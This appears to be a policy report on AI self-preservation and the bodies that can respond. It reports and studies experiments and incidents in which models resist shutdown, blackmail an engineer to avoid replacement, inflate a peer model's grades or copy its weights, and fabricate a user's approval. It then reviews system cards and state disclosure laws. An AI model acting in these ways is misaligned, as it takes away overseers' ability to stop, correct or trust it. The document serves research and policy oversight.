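# Governance Responses to Reports of AI Self-Preservation: Disclosure, Pre-Release Testing and Independent Evaluators

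## Self-preservation reports and the bodies that can respond

In AI research, self-preservation means behaviour that keeps a model running or unchanged, whatever the cause. The best-known report of it came from a developer, Anthropic, in May 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) for the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test in which Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional firm. The model read emails implying that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer handling the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic released the model anyway and made its account of the test public.

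Possible responses to a finding like this range from publishing the result to ordering a model off the market. Different bodies control these responses, and the one that knows most about a model is usually the company that sells it.

### What the terms mean

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts behaviour as self-preservation when an agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as producing text) prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. It classifies behaviour by what the agent does and treats the agent's stated reasons as separate information, because they can differ from whatever drives its actions. It excludes some behaviour that looks similar: checking the facts or trying a legitimate lesser fix first, declining to take part in the scenario at all, and doing the whole task badly. An assistant that double-checks a shutdown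 order and then carries it out, for example, should not be counted as an incident.

Shutdown resistance is narrower than self-preservation. It covers only actions by a model that prevent or delay a shutdown its operators intend, so a model that dodges retraining shows self-preservation without resisting shutdown. Loss of control is much broader and means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A model can resist one shutdown command and still turn off when an engineer stops the server. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, treats self-preserving behaviour as one of seven warning signs of loss of control. The others include deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

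A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. An evaluation is a structured test that puts a model in a chosen situation and records what it does. Evaluations can measure capability (what a model can do) or propensity (what it tends to do when it has the chance). The blackmail test measured propensity. Developers report such results in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The system card for Opus 4 runs to more than 120 pages. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release.

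### Why a system with a goal might avoid shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once it is off. The goal is harmless, and the argument also applies to almost any other simple goal, apart from odd ones such as turning oneself off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, including staying in operation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

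In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues modeled shutdown as a state that a system cannot leave. They proved that under most reward functions, which score outcomes and so stand in for goals, the policy that earns the most over the long run avoids shutdown because shutdown cuts off every other outcome. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that can move into a left room, a right room or a shutdown state. If its goal ranks the three at random, shutdown comes first a third of the time. With ninety-nine rooms instead of two, shutdown comes first one time in a hundred. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a system certain of its objective has reason to disable its off switch unless the person controlling the switch is perfectly rational. A system that is unsure what people want has some reason to let them decide.

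The arguments predict self-preserving behaviour without implying a wish to live, and the same behaviour can arise in other ways that don't require one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a case in which people want a system to shut down, and the system collects reward for each step it takes towards shutdown. It may then earn more by staying on and taking such steps indefinitely. A language model may also just play a character who fears shutdown. Zhang and colleagues point out that this role-play can do real harm once the model acts through tools.

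Researchers dispute how far the theory reaches. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have many goals at once, including respect for people's preferences, and that a step which serves one goal can defeat another. Even if staying on helps a system play chess, predicting what it will do requires knowing its other goals and how much weight each carries. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to ask what follows if a system's desires are random. One result was a bias towards keeping those desires as they are, which bears more directly on retraining than on shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* faults Turner and colleagues for moving from shutdown avoidance to the accumulation of resources without extended argument. The theory therefore gives a reason to test capable models for self-preservation, but it does not predict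 how often a particular model will show it or establish that the behaviour ends in catastrophe.

### Who can respond

Seven kinds of actor matter most.

- Developers train the models and decide on their release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the largest.
- The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models and works on ways to reduce their risks.
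- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which went by the name US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is a small government unit that tests models by agreement with developers.
- The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and of the public bodies here it comes closest to an ordinary regulator.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, receives the reports of critical safety incidents that the state law SB 53 requires from frontier developers.
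- METR, a nonprofit research group in California, measures how capable and how autonomous models are.
- Apollo Research, an evaluator with its roots in London, specialises in scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend.

The two government institutes have expertise but little power over the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the British institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, the American institute, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about its independence.

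### From a finding to a decision

The steps between a worrying result and any action on it are a test, an interpretation, disclosure, an outside check and a decision to release, restrict or stop the model. Their order varies, and in the Opus 4 case the outside check came before disclosure.

Testing a model requires access to it, and at first only the developer has that access. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4 from different points in training, including versions without the usual safety training. It could also examine the training process. Early snapshots were far too ready to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a conversation starts. While investigating this, the company discovered that it had mistakenly omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. An outside tester could have seen the bad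 behaviour but would have had little chance of finding the missing dataset. At this stage the developer has nearly all the information and nearly all the power, since it can retrain the model before anyone else hears of the problem.

Someone then has to interpret the result. Anthropic judged that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. It also judged that the model nearly always acted openly and that the concerns did not amount to a major new risk. It conceded that a more capable model with more powerful tools might increase the risk somewhat. Outsiders can disagree, but they rely on the excerpts the company publishes.

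Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a common scale for such arguments, with warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that converge on the same behaviour. At level 5, the means of control have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The blackmail test, taken alone, would be level 1. They take no position on which level the world has reached. The scale has no legal force, and the developer's interpretation is still the one that counts when a model is released.

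Anthropic's leadership received a capabilities report with the scores from every snapshot, the British and American institutes were to get a minimally redacted copy, and the public got the system card. The card was enough to prompt wide press coverage. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* quoted Aengus Lynch, who describes himself as an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, as writing that blackmail appeared "across all frontier models". That coverage depended on Anthropic's choice to publish so much detail. Governments do not always provide such detail themselves. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it had completed in August.

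The outside check on Opus 4 had two parts, and neither covered the blackmail finding in the released model. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found such high rates of both, in situations where deception was useful to the model's goal, that it wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Anthropic found the results highly concerning but attributed them largely to the problem with harmful system prompts, which it then reduced. Anthropic may well have been right about the cause, but at release it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model to confirm the fix. It relied on its own tests of similar scenarios when it said the final version behaved roughly like other models on the market.

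The British and American institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, but for different dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous capabilities. Their access depends on the companies' consent, which can lapse. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September 2026 that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. The institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models in December, so this was not a standing ban. An outside evaluator in this position gets information when the developer allows it, and can then advise or publish within the terms it has agreed to.

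Anthropic itself decided what safeguards Opus 4 required. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with oversight from the board of directors and a separate trust. The company released Opus 4 under a stricter standard than any earlier Claude model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons development. It did not cite the blackmail result, which concerned the model's inclinations rather than the capabilities covered by the framework's thresholds. The policy's scope looked different a year later, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 listed "high-stakes misalignment risks" among the areas the company assessed under the policy.

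Of the bodies listed above, only the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises models, has the legal authority to restrict a model on the market or withdraw it against its developer's wishes. California's emergency office collects reports, but the state's attorney general brings any court case. The British institute and CAISI can warn ministers or officials, while METR and Apollo can warn the developer and, where their agreements permit, everyone else.

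Timing limits what any of these bodies can do. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4 drew partly on reviews of real use inside the company, so employees were already using versions of the model before its release. Apollo's advice on the early snapshot also covered internal use, but Anthropic alone decided whether to follow it.

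## What the shutdown experiments found and how they are read

Anthropic's blackmail test placed a model in a fictional office scenario. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, ran a simpler test. It gave models a dull task, warned them partway through of a coming shutdown, and recorded what they did. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper on how language models write about their own ending, reports that Palisade's study included more than 100,000 trials across 13 models. Thorstad, who doubts the larger risk, still considers the study the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far.

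### An arithmetic quiz with a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade gave each model a list of maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would run a script that shut it down. A model that allowed the shutdown would not finish the list. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model answered further problems, which it could do only by interfering with the shutdown.

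According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He finds this unsurprising because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to see the shutdown as more than an interruption.

When Palisade included an instruction to accept shutdown in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when Palisade specified that the model should allow the shutdown even if it got in the way of the task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction".

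*Existential Indifference* gives a peak of 97% for the same study, under explicit instructions not to interfere. This differs from the figures of 0%, 2% and 72% because of the wording of the instruction and where Palisade put it, so a rate quoted without its prompt is close to useless. The three lower figures are for an instruction in the user's message. Palisade also tried the system prompt, and BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, notes that models resisted more when the instruction was there. This is the opposite of what anyone relying on the system prompt to control a model would want, since developers generally intend it to take priority over what a user types.

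A participant in one of BlueDot's one-week projects ran a small replication, using Palisade's public code on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The system prompt asked the model to allow shutdown even if it had not finished its task. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. Palisade had reported 23.4% for the same model and condition, but the small sample could account for much of the difference. The effect can therefore be reproduced outside Palisade, at least for this model.

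### Confusion or a drive to finish

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a more ordinary explanation in 2025. They built a close copy of the quiz, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning it wrote before acting. The user's requests for a full set of answers and a shutdown were incompatible, and the model's reasoning often showed confusion about which mattered more. Sometimes it treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle.

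They then rewrote the instruction so that shutdown clearly took priority, and told the model to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in all three models tested. It stayed at zero when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system, the condition in which a wish to survive should have been easiest to see. All three models also complied when the shutdown order came at the end, after they had submitted their answers. The BlueDot participant tried the same style of instruction on o4-mini and saw no resistance in 100 runs.

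The DeepMind researchers concluded that the quiz is a poor way to detect a survival drive. They thought it showed a risk of accidents, in which an unclear order leads a capable agent to do something nobody wanted. They did not claim that their wording would work in other settings, and they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed a survival drive. It thought the models were largely trying to finish the task, so DeepMind had refuted a hypothesis Palisade did not hold. It added that giving shutdown absolute priority had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested, and that its argument did not depend on this result. With enough searching, a researcher can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and probably one that produces it. Palisade said it had found the resistance on roughly its second attempt, though outsiders cannot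 verify this.

Both groups therefore attribute most of the behaviour to the task, but people disagree about how worrying a drive to finish is. The theory of instrumental convergence does not require a system to value survival for its own sake. A system that concludes in each new job that staying on would help might be as hard to stop as one that values survival in itself. But if one clear sentence can override the drive, whoever writes the instructions is still in control, which is far better than facing a goal that the model picked up in training and carries into every job. The main question is whether clear instructions will keep working in unforeseen situations, with agents that developers train to persist through longer and longer tasks.

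Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) think unclear instructions explain much of the quiz result, so in *Instrumental Choices* they designed tests to avoid that problem. They gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, each with written policies, an official way to do the work and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In some jobs the shortcut meant disabling controls that would shut down a machine or end a training run, while in others it meant actions such as taking another team's budget. Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

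Blocking the official route increased shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs. Telling the models that the job was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it less often once it was no longer useful for the job. The researchers reviewed the transcripts and confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut for the sake of the task. In 74 of them, the model had tried the official route first.

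This is how a system that prioritized finishing its task would behave, and unclear shutdown instructions cannot explain it here. However, the rates are far below those in the quiz, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

### Blackmail with no task at stake

Anthropic followed its Opus 4 test with a study of what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful action that a model takes against its operator's wishes while working as an agent. The study covered 16 models from several developers. Rogelberg reported in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) that the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive data. The best-known scenario closely resembled the Opus 4 test, with the shutdown set for 5 p.m.

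Models from more than one developer resorted to blackmail, and some leaked confidential material to competitors, even when instructed not to. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's later account of how it dealt with the problem, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Opus 4. Anthropic reported no cases of such behavior in real use of Claude.

An unfinished task cannot explain all of this behavior. In one version of the experiment, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them their replacement shared their priorities, but most still turned to blackmail. Some responses cited the harm to the company from losing the model, some questioned the description of the new system, and some simply stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including doubts about whether the situation was real.

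Google DeepMind reached a more reassuring view in March 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, its researchers traced blackmail and similar conduct largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, which companies almost never use in practice, the behaviour dropped to almost nothing. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that models with no goal also resorted to blackmail. Differences in the scenarios and the generations of models may explain the conflict, but nobody has settled it.

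Anthropic now believes that its own models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour was mostly present after pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. It says later safety training failed to remove the tendency because nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chat in which the model used no tools. Training on near-copies of the test in which the model behaved well cut misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the model's responses also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic achieved the same rate with a much smaller set of examples in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, though these hardly resemble the test.

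Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, so the 96% figure is no longer current. But a low score on this test may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero by training on scenarios like those in the test, yet it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5 and later models. A regulator that set a pass mark on one well-known test would encourage more training of this kind. Anthropic also concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own initiative.

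### Models that protect other models

In spring 2026 Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reported that models also act to keep other models running, which they called peer-preservation. In the set-up Kahn describes, a model at a fictional AI company had to grade another model's work or manage the files that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions did not ask the model to protect the other one, and Song said they also left out the goal-stressing language that DeepMind had blamed for earlier results.

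All seven models in the study protected the other model at significant rates by inflating its grades, interfering with its shutdown or moving its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of cooperating well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro moved the weights in up to 97% of trials, a figure unrelated to Palisade's 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal damages oversight much less than a falsified grade because the operator can still get the job done another way.

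A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, covered five of the models and confirmed that they did more for a partner they had worked well with, but the size of the effect was less consistent. Rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and when the California team reran that model on an unchanged set-up, it could not reproduce its own published numbers either. The company that hosts a model may alter it without telling anyone, which is a problem for any rule that relies on a published rate.

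The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job over a bad grade, and the models skewed their assessments about as much. Rogelberg quotes the California researchers' suggestion that "something resembling AI solidarity" might be at work. The similar result with a human counts against that explanation and fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague. Song told Kahn that her team does not know the cause. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text and an overly broad idea of harm produced by safety training.

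Protecting another model differs from self-preservation because the model that acts is in no danger, but the two seem to be linked. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when it was alone and in 31% when it knew of a peer. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a separate experiment on four models, found larger increases, from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. A model that passes a shutdown test alone may therefore fail it when it knows of a peer, which matters because companies increasingly run agents in groups and have some of them supervise others.

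### What more recent models do

Most of the models in these experiments are now out of date. In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, which reports a large shutdown test on newer ones. They inserted a stop request at various points in recordings of agents working on software jobs and noted what each model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator.

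Across 63,000 tests, seven models failed to obey 0.8% and 3.6% of requests on two standard sets of programming tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Asking for a delay or continuing the task counted as a failure, so this measure is broader than Palisade's, which makes the low rates more notable.

The rates rose for most models when the researchers removed the signature check. The table gives the results for one of the programming sets, Terminal-Bench 2. The last column shows how often a model obeyed a fake request that the researchers planted in the data it was reading, again with no way to check the source.

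| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed, with signature check | Genuine requests not obeyed, without check | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

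Fable 5 went from perfect obedience to ignoring almost a quarter of genuine requests, but it obeyed only one fake request. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request and most of the fake ones. An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so a low rate of resistance doesn't by itself show that a model is safe.

Distrust does not explain every failure, since 61% of those in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. When models could check the signature, they disobeyed least on all three sets if the notice said the team had cancelled the task, as one would expect if models continue mainly to finish the work. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method would give a perfect score to a model that manipulated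 its operator into never asking it to stop.

The developers' 2026 system cards give broader judgements about alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had "no new concerning alignment properties", and it described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish, and reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, highlighted OpenAI's statement in the same card that if Astra tried to underperform covertly on a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

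A model can also score low because nobody tried the scenario that would have made it misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But when they searched simulated workplaces for other failures, they still found recent models that covertly altered work the models objected to. They warn against ranking models on such results, because they tailored many details of the scenarios to the models they used in the search and may have missed the version that would have made another model fail.

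### From the results to policy

Thorstad describes how these experiments are used in arguments about catastrophe. The argument is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, so without substantial intervention some future systems probably will too, and some of those will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He expects little dispute about current systems or about resistance in some future ones, but he thinks the evidence does not support the step to catastrophe.

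His reasons all concern the Palisade study. It used a single task, a quiz that involved no serious harm. Most of the resistance that remained after a plain instruction came from Grok 4, which was one of 13 models and already had a poor reputation for safety. When DeepMind later used clearer wording, the models it tested stopped resisting.

Some of these objections now hold up better than others. Researchers have seen models disobey stop requests in ordinary programming work as well as in a maths quiz. The disobedience is also no longer mostly limited to Grok. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was among the most obedient models when it could check a request, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi were the least obedient. Already in 2025, o4-mini resisted shutdown in some runs despite an instruction to comply. Clear wording helps a great deal, but some models carried on after confirming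 that a plainly worded order was genuine.

The objection about harm still stands. A model finishing a repair before it stops doesn't show what it would do if carrying on meant disaster, and a model that cares about people's welfare might well behave differently in that case. The blackmail scenario did involve harm to a person, but the person was fictional and the harm was nothing close to a catastrophe. Thorstad's argument seems to me the stronger one on the step that matters most for existential risk.

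However, few of the measures that governments are considering depend on that step. A duty to test for shutdown resistance, or to publish the results, is justified if there is a realistic chance that an agent with access to a company's systems will fail to stop when its operator tells it to, and the experiments support that conclusion. An order to withdraw a model is more severe, and a score from a staged scenario would be a weak basis for it.

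Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism, and she told Kahn that the answer is full monitoring of what models think and do. She is plainly right for the operator of an agent that will not stop, but the mechanism matters more to someone choosing a remedy, because a fix for confusion may do nothing about a drive to finish. Laboratory results can also be mistaken for real-world events. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, files the California experiment as an incident or hazard, although the company and the threatened models were part of a staged test. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view.

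If confusion is the main cause, the problem resembles a badly labelled stop button. A regulator would ask developers to decide in advance which instructions take priority, give agents a way to verify a stop order, test many wordings, and publish the exact prompts alongside how often models failed to stop. It would have little reason to hold back a model that stops reliably when the order is clear.

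If models resist shutdown because they are driven to finish tasks, clearer instructions won't be enough, since no developer can write one for every conflict between a task and an order. The regulator would want tests that interrupt real work at different points, with other agents present, repeated for each new model. It would also want an off switch that works without the model's cooperation and that the model cannot reach. Thorstad cautions that some technical methods for making systems accept shutdown also make them worse at their work, so it is worth knowing how common shutdown resistance is before requiring those methods.

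A true survival drive would be the hardest case for a regulator, because a model that had one might behave well in a test in order to stay in use. Good scores would therefore be weak evidence of safety. The regulator would need evidence about how the developer trained the model and uses it internally, as well as the power to act before release. To show that a model has such a drive, an experiment would have to find that it resists shutdown when it has no unfinished task, has received a clear and genuine order to stop, and does not suspect a test. None of the experiments described here meets all of those conditions.

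## What developers publish about a model's behaviour at release

People outside a company learn about its tests mainly from the system card. Developers began publishing these documents before any law required it, and faced few consequences for skipping one. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, and a week later Google still had not published it.

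A California law has required publication since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. All three let developers largely choose which tests to run, so whether the public hears about shutdown resistance still depends mostly on the developers.

### What recent cards report

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, on 1 September 2026. The card runs to more than 200 pages, and its table of contents lists no section on shutdown. Self-preservation appears as one score in an automated audit. An investigator model puts the new model in a simulated situation and probes its behaviour, and a judge model scores the transcript on several dozen traits. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these investigations on each model, using about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and charts the average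 self-preservation score with a 95% confidence interval.

The score does not measure how often the model resists shutdown, because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every trait, including transcripts in which nobody tries to switch the model off. If 20 of the 4,100 investigations involved a shutdown and the model got the worst possible score, 10, in all of them, its average would rise by only about 0.05 points. Anthropic warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. It gives no transcript of self-preserving behaviour and no wording of a stop order alongside the chart.

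The card gives much more detail about related behaviour that Anthropic saw in its own offices. In one case, Fable 5.1 tried to free up computing capacity by deleting something, which required a user's explicit approval. The model fabricated a quotation in which the user approved. According to Anthropic, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored involved working around restrictions. Anthropic also lists seven blind spots in its audit, including very long tasks and situations with several agents. The gap in multi-agent coverage matters here because the peer-preservation experiments found that some models resisted shutdown far more often when they knew of another model.

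Anthropic had an older model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 rated the draft accurate but listed some omissions, including two observations related to an incident in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. Anthropic replied that outside partners had made these observations and that it needed third-party approval to describe them. Anthropic considered both less concerning than the incident it did report, but readers cannot check that judgment. Contracts with outside testers can evidently keep a finding out of a card even when the developer is willing to disclose it.

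OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's. The safety overview in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focuses on whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within the scope of its task, and gives no figure for shutdown resistance. Its main figure on misaligned behaviour comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but readers also need the number of flags to know how often either model misbehaved.

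OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to the card. Six days after release, it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both points affect how much readers can trust the results.

Other developers use different categories. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) divides the model's safety-relevant behaviour into malicious use and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas of severe risk (weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation) and describes its approach to misalignment as "exploratory". The company publishes its full results in these safety reports and summarises them in the model cards, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. An operator choosing between two agents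 can't compare one company's average audit score with another's report that flags fell by half.

### What California requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

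A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

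A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must report basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The duty begins when a developer makes the model available to others, so a company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use.

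A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the confidential portal for these summaries, which are exempt from requests under the state's public records law.

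Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Only the attorney general can sue large developers for breaches. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for companies with revenue above $500 million unless there are many violations.

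If a large developer found before release that its model often ignored stop orders, that would not by itself meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where there is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that ignores a stop order to finish a software repair falls far short of that threshold.

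The duty to publish therefore depends on whether the test was part of an assessment under the company's own framework. These frameworks were built mainly around dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covers twelve companies' policies, notes that every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model copying itself autonomously. Shutdown resistance is a tendency rather than a capability, so it can easily fall outside such a framework. If a company's researchers found it in an experiment that was not part of a framework assessment, SB 53 probably would not require the company to publish the result.

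SB 53 still prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so the company would take a legal risk by claiming that the model always stops on command. A company that had promised shutdown tests in its framework would also break the law by skipping them. This gives companies an incentive to promise less in their frameworks.

Anthropic would find it harder to leave such a result out, because it assesses alignment risk under its own policy. In the September card, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. A serious failure to obey stop orders would bear directly on that rating.

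### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, much like California's law, distinguishes frontier developers from large frontier developers, which must publish frameworks and follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as in California.

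The RAISE Act's main addition is an office with the power to write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) places it in the state's Department of Financial Services, an agency better known for supervising banks and insurers. Developers must also file disclosures. These provisions alone do not require developers to publish a shutdown result that their framework does not cover, but the new office might ask for more detail than California does if its powers extend that far.

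Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act requires a yearly independent audit of compliance, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the significant step beyond the other two states. It also requires public transparency reports for new frontier models (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

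The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the framework and audit duties a year later. An auditor could then find that a company had promised to test for shutdown resistance but failed to do so, or that it ran the test and left out the result. A compliance audit may find no violation if the company never promised to test. All three laws share this gap, and they are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard.

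### What goes to Brussels and what the public sees

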